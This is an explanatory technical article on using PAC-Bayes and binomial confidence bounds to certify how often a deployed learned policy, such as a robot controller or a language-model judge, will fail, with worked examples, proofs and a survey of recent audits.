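# PAC-Bayes bounds as certificates of a deployed learned policy's failure rate

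## What it means to certify a policy's failure rate

A PAC-Bayes bound is a statistical guarantee on the average error of a randomised learned rule, computed from a finite sample of data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a framework from the 1980s for proving that a rule learned from examples will also do well on new ones. "Bayes" refers to two probability distributions over rules, one fixed before anyone looks at the data and one chosen afterwards. David McAllester introduced the bounds in the late 1990s for ordinary prediction problems. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied them to robots that must avoid obstacles or grasp objects they have not encountered before. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply them to language-model judges, which decide whether another model's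 output is safe. In both cases the bound serves as a certificate. After testing a system a limited number of times, a developer can use it to put a limit on how often the system will fail in use, with a known risk of being wrong.

### Policies, episodes and failure rates

A policy is a learned rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a system observes to what it does. For example, a drone's policy turns depth-sensor readings into steering commands, and an AI judge's policy turns a prompt and a response into a verdict. A policy's behaviour depends on its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A large network has billions of them.

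An episode is one complete run of the policy on one task. Episodes differ in their environment, a word that Majumdar and colleagues use for anything external to the robot, such as the layout of the obstacles, a gust of wind, or the object on the table. Each episode scores 1 for failure and 0 for success, which statisticians call the 0–1 loss. For the drone, a collision scores 1. For the judge, an episode is a single prompt and response, and a wrong verdict scores 1.

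A failure rate is only as meaningful as the rule for what counts as failure, and the right rule is less obvious than it looks. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for testing policies that an outside vendor supplies without revealing their workings. It scores an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget, because a policy can avoid every safety violation by ending each episode at once, or finish all its tasks while routinely breaking the safety limits.

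The theory assumes that episodes come from a probability distribution D over environments. We only need to be able to sample from D. We don't need to write it down, and couldn't for real obstacle fields or real users. The true failure rate R is the probability that the policy fails on an episode drawn from D. R depends on both the policy and D, so the same drone can have different failure rates in open fields and woodland. The observed failure rate is k/n, where k is the number of failures in an audit sample of n episodes.

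The observed failure rate can differ substantially from the true rate by chance. Suppose a policy fails in 10% of episodes and an auditor runs 100 of them. The auditor expects 10 failures, but the chance of seeing 5 or fewer is about 6%. An auditor who saw 5 and reported a 5% failure rate would understate the true rate by half, even without making a mistake in the testing.

Probability theory can limit this kind of luck only if the episodes are independent draws from the same distribution. According to *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review of robot learning, a common distribution makes every sample represent the same population, and independence makes the observed average settle around the true one. To make the episodes independent, GS and colleagues reset their simulator to a new random state and redraw all the random disturbances before each episode.

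Independence is also why episodes are counted rather than steps. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, note that in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error to earn reward, each state depends on the actions before it, which violates the independence assumption behind the classical bounds. A drive of 10,000 video frames is therefore one observation of whether the car completes a drive safely. Similarly, a hundred flights through one warehouse provide a lot of information about that warehouse, but they are not a hundred draws from a distribution over warehouses.

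### What a certificate guarantees

Fix a small probability δ, such as 0.05. A certificate is an upper limit U on the failure rate, computed from the audit sample by a procedure chosen beforehand, such that for every possible distribution D

P(R ≤ U) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability P is over the draw of the n episodes. For a fixed policy, the true failure rate R is a fixed, unknown number, and only the upper limit U depends on which episodes were drawn. If a thousand auditors each drew their own sample and applied the same procedure with δ = 0.05, we would expect at most about 50 to get a limit below the true rate. An auditor could not tell from their own data whether their limit was one of these.

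"95% confidence" describes the reliability of the procedure. It does not mean that this policy has a 95% chance of being safe, or that it succeeds in 95% of episodes. For example, a procedure could ignore the data and randomly report an upper limit of 0% one time in twenty and 100% otherwise. Its limit is wrong at most 5% of the time, so it satisfies the inequality above, but every 0% limit it reports for a policy with a nonzero failure rate is wrong. Useful certificates avoid this by basing the limit on the observed failures, but the guarantee still applies to the procedure as a whole.

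The largest failure rate the user will accept, p*, is easy to confuse with δ because both are often 5%. GS and colleagues treat the two separately and approve a policy only if its certified limit U is no higher than p*. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% makes false certificates rarer and increases U, but does not change p*.

The definition doesn't require U to be small, so "the failure rate is at most 100%" is a valid certificate for any policy at any confidence. A certificate is vacuous when it is too weak to rule out anything of interest, and vacuous bounds have long been a problem for the theory. Lamb and colleagues observe that older generalisation bounds are typically vacuous for modern networks, which have far more weights than training examples. Zitouni and colleagues say the same of early PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning on tasks where rewards far in the future matter.

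Whether a bound is vacuous depends partly on what it is used for. An upper bound of 50% on the failure rate is of little use for a policy that chooses between two verdicts, since a coin flip would also be wrong half the time. Majumdar and colleagues certified that a grasping policy would succeed at least 70.6% of the time, and so fail at most 29.4% of the time. That bound is far from vacuous as a result in learning theory, but few factories would install a robot arm based on it.

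### KL divergence and binary kl

PAC-Bayes bounds need a way to measure how far one probability distribution lies from another. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same list of outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln [P(i) / Q(i)],

where the sum runs over the outcomes i and ln is the natural logarithm. For continuous quantities an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Two bell curves of equal width whose centres lie one standard deviation apart have a KL divergence of 0.5; at two standard deviations it is 2. It is not a distance in the everyday sense, since KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) generally differ.

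An episode that ends in failure or success has only two outcomes, so a single number, the probability of failure, describes its distribution. Applied to two failure rates p and q, the KL divergence becomes

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)],

written in small letters and known as the binary kl. Take an observed rate of 2% and a supposed true rate of 10%. The first term is 0.02 × ln 0.2, or about −0.032. The second is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.90), or about 0.083. Hence kl(0.02, 0.10) ≈ 0.051.

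If the true failure rate is 10%, the chance of observing a rate of 2% or less in n independent episodes is at most e^(−n × 0.051), where 0.051 is kl(0.02, 0.10). For 100 episodes, this bound is about 0.006. A larger binary kl means stronger evidence against the supposed rate. The plain difference between the two rates is a poorer guide, especially for systems that rarely fail. For example, 42% and 50% are also eight points apart, but kl(0.42, 0.50) is only about 0.013, because an observed rate varies much more by chance in the middle of the scale than near zero.

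Given the observed rate p and an allowance c, the limit is the largest q with kl(p, q) ≤ c. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.0513, the limit is 10%. The better PAC-Bayes certificates take this form, with an allowance that shrinks as the number of episodes grows.

### Other guarantees called certificates

The word "certificate" has at least three other meanings in the same literature, and two are easy to confuse with this one because they involve randomness or noise.

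*Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposed that a reinforcement-learning algorithm should issue a certificate for its current policy before each episode, so that a person can step in if the figure is poor. Their "optimality certificate" bounds how far the policy's expected return (its total reward) can fall below the best achievable. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys the many related results and describes the standard guarantee as a policy that is "ε-close to optimal" with probability at least 1 − δ. A policy can be close to optimal and still fail often. If the best possible policy for a hard task fails in 40% of episodes, one within a percentage point of it may fail in 41%.

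Dann and colleagues also define a "return certificate", an interval for the policy's own expected return, which is much closer to a failure-rate certificate. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, it would be an interval for the success rate. It can also take into account the particular case, such as a patient's medical background, whereas a failure-rate certificate gives one average over all episodes. However, their algorithms only work with finite sets of states and actions, which excludes a robot that steers from raw camera images.

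Like the PAC-Bayes proposal, randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise, but it adds the noise to the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, run an image classifier on many noisy copies of an image and return the most common class. Suppose there are two classes, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the classifier picks one class with probability 0.99 when the noise is added. Then the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same under any change to the image smaller than about 2.33σ, measured as the length of the vector of pixel changes. The theorem guarantees only that the answer at that input is stable, and the answer may still be wrong.

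Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to policies by adding noise to the observation at every step. They certify that the expected total reward over an episode stays above a threshold even if an adversary tampers with the observations, provided the total tampering stays within a fixed budget. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) seeks the same kind of lower bound. The PAC-Bayes proposal also uses a noisy policy with a noise scale σ, but it perturbs the weights rather than the observations. It guards against an unlucky sample of environments and offers no protection against somebody who picks them maliciously.

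Formal verification seeks a proof about every input in a stated region. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how one leading tool does this. The user writes the desired property as an inequality, F(x) > 0 for all states x in a box. The program finds a linear function that lies below F everywhere in the box. If this function stays above zero, the property holds. If not, the program splits the box into smaller ones, where a linear function can fit F more closely, and tries again. The method does not rely on sampling, so its guarantee has no δ.

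Such a proof, when one is possible, is stronger than any statistical certificate. It requires a mathematical model of how the system responds to the policy's actions, and a property that can be written as a formula, which "the response is unsafe" cannot. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still describe the verification of neural networks as "an open problem" in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A failure-rate certificate requires only that we can run the policy and score the result, but it allows some failures. For example, a robot could meet a 2% limit and still crash every time it encounters a glass door, as long as glass doors appear in fewer than one episode in fifty.

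### The proposal and its premises

In the proposal examined here, a developer trains a policy and then adds Gaussian noise to its weights, drawing fresh noise for each run. This defines a distribution over weights around the trained ones, called the posterior. The developer measures how often the perturbed policies fail on the sampled episodes. A PAC-Bayes theorem then gives an upper bound on the posterior's true average failure rate, based on the observed average, the number of episodes and the KL divergence between the posterior and a reference distribution over weights, called the prior. The developer offers this bound as a certificate of how often the deployed system will fail, which is valid only if several conditions hold.

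- The 0–1 score records failure as the people who rely on the certificate understand it.
- The sampled episodes are independent draws from one distribution.
- The developer fixes the prior without looking at the episodes that enter the bound. Without this and the independence of the episodes, the standard theorem does not apply.
- The policy tolerates noise. There must be a noise scale at which the perturbed policies still do their job and the KL divergence is small compared with the number of episodes.
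- The sample is large enough to yield a limit that is not vacuous, and the result is worth having next to a held-out bound, the certificate that comes from simply testing one fixed policy on fresh episodes.
- The system in use is the noisy policy, or a further argument carries the guarantee over to a single policy without noise. Herceg (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control*, says plainly that the theorem certifies a distribution of controllers, and supplies the extra argument for linear systems with quadratic costs. Lamb and colleagues take another route, with no weight noise at all: they compress the judge's learned adjustments into a short code and certify that one judge.
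- Deployment draws its episodes from the distribution that the developer sampled. For a language-model judge, Lamb and colleagues spell out what has to stay unchanged: the weights of the model under supervision, its decoding procedure, its system prompt and the distribution of the prompts that users send.

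## What an audit of a fixed policy proves by itself

The simplest way to certify a policy is to freeze its weights, run it on n fresh episodes and count the failures. This requires no added noise or access to the policy's workings, so the result is a baseline for any PAC-Bayes certificate. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) calls the resulting upper bound on the failure rate the test set bound. The bound assumes that episodes are independent, which nobody can verify from the data. It also requires the developer to commit to a policy without knowing the test episodes, a condition the auditor can enforce.

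### The exact binomial limit

If a policy has true failure rate p, the number of failures in n independent episodes follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The chance of k failures or fewer is

B(k; n, p) = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j),

where j runs from 0 to k and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j episodes fail. This chance falls as p rises, because a worse policy is less likely to produce a good record. The Clopper–Pearson limit U, published in 1934, is the largest p for which B(k; n, p) is still at least δ. With δ = 0.05, any failure rate above U would make a record this good a less than one-in-twenty event.

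To prove that U is a valid certificate, suppose it falls below the true rate R. Then the limit excludes R, so B(k; n, R) < δ. Let k* be the largest count for which B(k*; n, R) < δ. The limit is wrong only if the audit produces k* or fewer failures, which has probability B(k*; n, R) < δ. The proof holds for every R and n, without approximation.

Many people instead report the mean score plus or minus two standard deviations. Langford points out that this method fails badly for good policies. If no episode fails, the standard deviation is zero, and the interval shrinks to exactly 0% whether the auditor ran ten episodes or ten thousand.

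### The Chernoff form

A computer finds the exact limit instantly, but it has no simple formula when k is above zero. Theorists often use a looser bound that is easier to manipulate. Let X be the number of failures and take any λ > 0. X is at most k exactly when e^(−λX) is at least e^(−λk). Markov's inequality limits the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level to its average divided by that level. Because the episodes are independent, the average of e^(−λX) is (1 − p + p e^(−λ))^n, and so

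B(k; n, p) ≤ e^(λk) (1 − p + p e^(−λ))^n.

The value of λ that makes the right-hand side smallest turns it into e^(−n kl(k/n, p)), where kl is the binary kl. Setting this equal to δ gives the Chernoff limit, which is the U above k/n that solves

kl(k/n, U) = ln(1/δ) / n.

Since kl(q, p) is at least 2(p − q)², the even simpler limit k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) also holds. It is usually named after Wassily Hoeffding.

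The square-root formula is a poor choice for certifying policies that rarely fail. With two failures in 100 episodes and 95% confidence, it gives an upper limit of 14.2% on the failure rate, compared with 7.5% from the Chernoff formula and 6.2% from the exact calculation. With no failures, it gives 12.2%, while the other two both give 3.0%. It comes much closer to the exact limit when the observed error rate is nearer 50%. For 38 errors in 100 examples, Langford obtains an upper limit of 50% from the square-root formula and 47% from the exact calculation.

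### How many episodes a rare failure takes

If no episode fails, B(0; n, p) is (1 − p)^n, and the exact limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n once n is more than a few dozen.

| Episodes, all successful | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Each tenfold reduction in the limit takes ten times as many episodes. If a robot needs five minutes per episode, including resetting the scene, the 2,995 episodes without a failure needed for a 0.1% limit take about 250 hours. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 episodes.

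The audit can also reject a policy that meets the standard. Suppose a regulator sets a 0.1% limit and allows 2,995 episodes, so that one failure means rejection. A policy whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1% meets the standard but passes only about 5% of the time, because the audit is designed to reject policies that are only slightly worse. Even a policy with a true rate of 0.01%, ten times better than the standard, passes only about 74% of the time.

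A larger audit that tolerates some failures is more likely to pass a good policy. GS and colleagues, whose CORE-RL procedure tests policies from outside vendors, calculate how many episodes an auditor needs to certify with 90% confidence that a policy fails at most 5% of the time. The audit needs 45 episodes if it allows no failures, 77 if it allows one, 105 if it allows two and 184 if it allows five. A policy that fails 1% of the time has a 64%, 82%, 91% and 99% chance of passing these audits, respectively. Policies with failure rates close to the 5% limit need many more episodes. An auditor who sees 100 failures, for example, needs 2,275 episodes, which is an observed failure rate of 4.4%.

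GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by starting with a few episodes and adding more only while certification remains feasible. Doing this naively breaks the guarantee, because the exact limit assumes that the auditor fixed n in advance. A policy that fails just over 5% of the time has nearly a 10% chance of passing the 45-episode audit. If the auditor responds to a single failure by extending the audit to 77 episodes, the total chance of a false certificate rises to about 14.5%, and further extensions raise it again.

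Some tests are designed for repeated looks at the data. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) develops one for deciding whether a new robot policy beats an old one. The evaluator starts with a score of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by a factor above 1 if the new policy did better and below 1 if it did worse. If the new policy is no better, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can stop and conclude that the new policy is better as soon as it does. On existing evaluation data, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard tests with a fixed sample size. However, it only compares the two policies, and one can be better than the other even when both are unsafe.

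### Choosing the best of several candidates

Developers rarely train one policy and test it once. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the policy from different stages of training, runs them all on the same 100 episodes and keeps one that never failed. Reporting the usual 3.0% limit (2.95% before rounding) for that checkpoint would be a mistake. If every checkpoint truly fails in 3% of episodes, and their failures are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one will complete all 100 episodes without failing. Its unrounded limit would then be slightly below its true failure rate.

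The union bound fixes this. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their individual chances, so the developer calculates each checkpoint's limit with an error probability of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The chance that any of the 20 limits is wrong is then at most 5%, and the developer can pick whichever checkpoint looks best. The limit for a clean record rises to 1 − 0.0025^(1/100), or 5.8%, the same as for a single policy with 50 clean episodes. Alternatively, the developer can run the chosen checkpoint on 100 fresh episodes, and the limit returns to 3.0% if none of them fails.

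The candidates do not need equal shares of the error probability. In what Langford calls the Occam's razor bound, the developer gives each candidate c a weight P(c) before seeing the data, with weights that add up to at most 1, and calculates its limit with error probability δP(c). For a clean record this gives roughly

U ≈ [ln(1/δ) + ln(1/P(c))] / n.

The penalty for choosing among candidate policies grows only with the logarithm of their number. With a million equally weighted policies and 100 episodes without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 15.5%. But a neural network's parameters can vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible policies. Dividing the weight equally among them gives each policy zero weight, which raises its limit to 100%.

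Langford proves that nobody can improve this bound much in general using only n, k, δ and P(c). The proof constructs a problem in which the candidates make their mistakes independently. The mistakes of similar neural networks are usually not independent, because a tiny change to the weights leaves most decisions unchanged. In the extreme case where all the candidates are the same policy, the ordinary test set bound applies, and the union bound is needlessly loose because it corrects for a choice that made no difference. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid much of this looseness by certifying the average failure rate of many similar policies at once.

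### Audits in practice

CORE-RL is a recent example of a held-out audit with a large sample. GS and colleagues trained four policies in each of three simulated environments. In one, a four-legged robot has a speed limit, and in the other two, a car and a simple point robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards. They froze each policy and ran 10,000 episodes for each combination of observation noise and action noise. Each type of noise had nine combinations, and they used the union bound to keep the overall confidence at 90%.

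Without any noise, only two of the twelve policies met the 5% standard, both from an algorithm that penalises safety violations during training. One failed in 0.81% of episodes, with a limit of 1.04%, and the other in 2.87%, with a limit of 3.28%. A third policy from the same algorithm failed in 4.60%, but its limit was 5.10%, so it was rejected after 10,000 episodes even though its true rate may well be below 5%. The combined definition of failure also affected the results, since one car policy reached its goal in all 10,000 episodes but exceeded its safety budget in 19.5% of them.

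The safety budget, which is the total safety cost a policy may incur in one episode, has a large effect on these results. GS and colleagues set it to 100 for their main results. At that budget, the average limit on the failure rate across the nine combinations was 3.3% for the point robot's best policy under small adversarial disturbances. With a budget of 25, the cost limit used in training, the average was 47.5%, although the statistics were equally sound.

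Audits of physical robots are far smaller. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 papers on robot policies that take images and spoken or written instructions. The most common range was 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none of the papers reported confidence intervals. *ScaleVLA* (2026) tested a policy with 552 billion parameters on a real robot in ten trials under familiar conditions and fifteen under unfamiliar ones. Even ten successes in ten trials would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 25.9% on the failure rate.

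Some studies report the uncertainty. *HAF-VLA* (2026) gives 95% intervals for the success rates of humanoid robots that attempted each task ten times. A method that never succeeded could have a true success rate of up to 28%, and one that succeeded three times could have a rate from 11% to 60%. *RoboLab* (2026) also used ten episodes per task, in simulation, but recommends at least 100 for conclusions about single tasks.

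Comparing policies also takes many trials, although small samples are somewhat more defensible when comparison is the only goal. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 independent trials per policy, at 5% significance and 80% power. Robot trials are often not independent, because they share an operator or a physical setup. Arkhangelskiy's robot moves many objects in each run, so his confidence intervals treat each run as one unit.

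### A proposal for the EU AI Act

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose using an audited upper bound on a system's failure rate as evidence that it complies with the EU AI Act. Articles 9 and 15 of the Act require risk management, accuracy and robustness from high-risk systems, but do not specify how developers should prove that they meet these requirements. Under the proposal, a regulator first fixes an acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations that the system must handle. The developer then has to show that the upper bound is no higher than the acceptable probability. It makes sense to separate these steps, because how much failure to accept is a political question, and a developer who set the threshold after the test could choose one that the system already meets.

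Levy and Perl's method for the second step, RoMA, is weaker than a direct count of failures. It takes one input, such as an image of a pedestrian, and generates many slightly altered versions. It records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer for each version and fits a normal distribution to these scores, transforming them first if necessary. The tail of the fitted curve gives the probability of a wrong answer. An extension, gRoMA, averages this probability over many inputs and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

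Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an emergency braking system and a limit of 10^−9 failures per hour, borrowed from aviation, but the example contains no test data. At one in a billion, the result depends on the normal curve about six standard deviations from its centre, where a practical sample contains no observations to check the curve against. In one validation, RoMA's estimate was within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer. That margin is small enough for most purposes, but it is more than a million times larger than 10^−9. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee fails when the scores are not normally distributed, which they say often happens when language models receive text with typing errors.

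The sample size is also a problem. Levy and Perl suggest calculating it with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 2.3 × 10^18 samples for a 10^−9 limit at 99% confidence, even if the average estimated failure rate is zero. The exact binomial limit would need about 4.6 billion failure-free episodes, still far beyond any road test. gRoMA also alters only images that the network already classifies correctly, so a pedestrian whom the network misses in an ordinary image would not count towards the certified failure rate.

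A regulator could keep the first step and replace the second with a Clopper–Pearson limit. This would make the certificates much easier to defend, but realistic thresholds would be closer to one in a thousand than one in a billion.

### Adding simulated episodes

Simulated episodes are cheap, so researchers have looked for ways to combine a few real episodes with many simulated ones. Simply pooling them is invalid, because the simulator may be wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a technique called prediction-powered inference to correct for this. They recreate each real test in simulation, run many further simulations, and estimate the real average score as

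average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score),

where the second average covers only the tests that they ran in both forms. This corrects the simulator's average error, and a confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in the correction.

The gain depends on how well the simulator predicts individual real results. Badithela and colleagues tested robots on picking up objects and putting them down, with partial credit for a successful grasp. For one policy, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 paired tests and 700 further simulations, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.160 on a scale from 0 to 1, which saved about a quarter of the real trials. At a correlation of 0.59 the saving was about a fifth, and at −0.05 there was none. More simulations cannot remove the uncertainty in the correction, which depends on the number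 of real tests. The guarantee also requires the extra simulated objects to come from the same distribution as the real ones, but in these experiments the researchers took them from a separate library, which they filtered to resemble the real set.

For rare failures, the possible gain is much smaller. The real failure rate can't exceed the simulated rate plus the rate of failures that the simulator misses, and only real episodes can put an upper limit on the rate of missed failures. If 100 paired episodes contain no missed failure, that limit is 3.0% at 95% confidence, however many simulations the developer adds. If those 100 real episodes were all successful, they prove the same 3.0% limit on the real failure rate without the simulator.

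Simulation helps more when failures are common and predictable. Suppose a policy fails in 30 of 100 real episodes, the simulator predicts every outcome correctly, and a very large number of simulations gives a failure rate of 30%. Combining the real and simulated results then gives an upper limit of about 33% on the failure rate, compared with about 38% from the real episodes alone.

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to run real tests in the situations where a failure seems most likely, then give those tests less weight in the average. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026), a learned model selected difficult scenes for 50 real-robot episodes. The weights were so uneven that the effective sample size, a standard measure of how much information a weighted sample carries, was only 12.44. Effective sample size can understate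 the benefit if the model does find the scenes where failures occur. If the model misses a type of failure, the few episodes that include it carry large weights and make the estimate unstable.

Many researchers now replace hand-built simulators with world models, neural networks that learn to predict what happens after each action, often as video. They can rank policies very well. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six robot policies, each with 90 matched sessions. A certificate requires accurate success rates, though, and some world models make the dangerous error of overestimating success. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested made tasks look easier than they were. The baseline models in *DreamTrue* (2026) generated videos of completed tasks after failed grasps. Improved training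 reduced the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, which is still too large to support a 1% limit on the failure rate.

In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) tested whether a world model that ranks policies well also makes real audits more informative. They used 45 policies for each of two simulated walking and running tasks, with the original simulator standing in for reality. The world model ranked the policies well (rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.80). However, its errors on individual episodes were almost uncorrelated between policies (average correlations of 0.007 and 0.090), so running two policies from the same starting conditions barely reduced the uncertainty in the comparison. At their largest audit budget, they could certify the best policy in 13.2% of selections for one task and in none for the other.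 When they trained ten policies per task further inside the frozen world model, the policies' real returns fell on average.

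## How the PAC-Bayes theorem works and how it applies to policies

PAC-Bayes bounds can handle neural networks, whose weights vary continuously, because the bounds certify a distribution over policies instead of a single policy. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (van Erven, 2014) describes them as a continuous version of the union bound.

John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator in 1997, and McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds soon afterwards. In 2001, John Langford and Matthias Seeger put the theorem into the binary kl form that most certificates now use. Maurer tightened that form and gave a short proof in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2013, first released in 2004). In *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), Catoni developed a different family of bounds, which can be slightly tighter.

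### Priors, posteriors and noisy policies

The prior P is a distribution over policies that the developer fixes before seeing the audit sample. The posterior Q is the distribution the developer wants to certify, and it may depend on the sample in any way. The names come from Bayesian statistics, where Bayes' rule combines a prior belief with data to give a posterior belief. PAC-Bayes doesn't require Q to be computed from P by Bayes' rule, and van Erven points out that the prior need not describe anyone's beliefs.

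*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to reinforcement learning and defines "prior" and "posterior" only by whether a distribution depends on the validation data. A developer can therefore use earlier training data to choose a good prior, as long as the episodes used to compute the certificate are separate. A bad prior makes the certificate loose but not invalid.

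The system uses the posterior Q as a noisy policy by drawing weights w from Q before each episode and keeping them until the episode ends. For neural networks, Q is usually a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights. Each w has a true failure rate R(w) and an observed failure rate r(w) on the n sampled environments. The noisy policy's true failure rate R(Q) and observed failure rate r(Q) are the averages of R(w) and r(w) over draws of w from Q.

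A bound on R(Q) gives little information about any particular draw from Q. Suppose 95% of the draws never fail and the other 5% always fail. A robot that draws new weights for each episode fails in 5% of episodes, but a manufacturer that draws once and installs the result permanently has a 5% chance of shipping a robot that never works. Catoni proves a separate bound for a single draw, in which the probability that the bound is wrong is taken over both the random draw and the random sample.

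### The theorem

For any prior P and any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n episodes, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

The left-hand side measures the gap between the observed and true failure rates, and the right-hand side bounds it. Part of the bound, ln(1/δ)/n, already appears in the Chernoff limit for a single fixed policy. The KL divergence loosens the bound to account for the data's influence on the posterior. The remaining term, ln(2√n), comes from the proof and grows slowly, from 3.0 for 100 episodes to 5.3 for 10,000.

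If training ignores the data, the developer can set Q equal to P, and the KL divergence is zero. The divergence grows as the data change the policy more. Catoni shows that the best prior for a given training method is the average of the posteriors it would produce over all possible samples. With this prior, the expected KL divergence equals the mutual information between the sample and the weights, a standard measure of how much one reveals about the other. Nobody can compute this prior, because it depends on the unknown distribution D.

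### Why the theorem holds

The proof below uses Maurer's ingredients in a slightly different order. Start with one fixed policy and write R for its true failure rate. The quantity to control is e^(n kl(k/n, R)), where k is the number of failures, because it becomes very large when the observed rate is misleading. From the definition of binary kl,

e^(n kl(k/n, R)) = (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n − k) / [R^k (1 − R)^(n − k)].

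To average this over samples, we multiply it by the binomial probability of k failures and add up the results. That probability contains the factor R^k (1 − R)^(n − k), which cancels the denominator and leaves

Σ C(n, k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n − k),

where k runs from 0 to n. The true failure rate has disappeared, so the average is the same for all policies that sometimes fail and sometimes succeed. For a policy that always or never fails, it is 1.

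Maurer uses Stirling's approximation for factorials to show that the sum is at most 2√n when n is at least 8. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) notes that a numerical check confirms this for smaller n. For 100 episodes, the sum is about 13.2 and the simpler bound is 20. Maurer also proves that the theorem holds unchanged when episodes receive scores anywhere between 0 and 1, which allows partial credit.

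Next, let M be the average of e^(n kl(r(w), R(w))) over policies w drawn from the prior. M depends on the sample. Because the developer fixed the prior before seeing the sample, we can exchange the order of averaging, and the average of M over samples is also at most 2√n. This step fails if the prior depends on the sample, since the prior could then put more weight on policies whose results are misleading. By Markov's inequality, M exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ.

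The posterior enters through a result called the change of measure. Write E_Q[h] for the average of a function h(w) when w comes from Q, and E_P for the same under P. For every Q,

E_Q[h] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^h].

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives a short proof. Multiply the prior probability of each w by e^(h(w)), then rescale so that the total is 1, and call the new distribution G. The definition of KL divergence gives

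KL(Q‖G) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[h] + ln E_P[e^h].

The inequality follows because a KL divergence is never negative. It is easiest to understand when there are finitely many candidates and Q puts all its weight on one of them, c. Then the inequality means that P(c)e^(h(c)) is at most the sum of such terms over all candidates, which is true because no term is negative.

Now take h(w) = n kl(r(w), R(w)). The last term in the change of measure becomes ln M, which is at most ln(2√n/δ) unless the sample is one of the unlucky ones. Therefore

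n E_Q[kl(r(w), R(w))] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ).

Jensen's inequality turns this bound on the average gap into the theorem's bound on the gap between the averages. Binary kl is jointly convex in its two arguments, so its value at the averages, kl(r(Q), R(Q)), is at most its average value, E_Q[kl(r(w), R(w))]. Dividing by n completes the proof.

Maurer identifies Markov's inequality as the loosest step. A more careful estimate of the sum would reduce the numerator of the allowance by at most 0.7, because the sum is at least √n for n ≥ 2 and the proof already bounds it by 2√n. When the posterior equals the prior, the theorem matches the Chernoff limit except for the extra ln(2√n)/n. Whether a better proof could remove this term was still an open question when Foong and colleagues wrote in 2021.

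### Calculating the limit

Suppose a noisy policy fails in 2% of 1,000 sampled episodes on average, the KL divergence is 10, and the developer wants 95% confidence. The allowance is (10 + 7.14)/1,000, or about 0.0171. The upper limit on the failure rate is the largest q for which kl(0.02, q) is at most 0.0171.

There is no simple formula for q, but kl(0.02, q) rises steadily as q increases from 2%, so a computer can find q by bisection. It first tries 51%, halfway between 2% and 100%, where the kl is too large. It then tries halfway between 2% and 51%, and so on. Twenty halvings narrow q to within one part in a million, which gives a limit of 5.8%.

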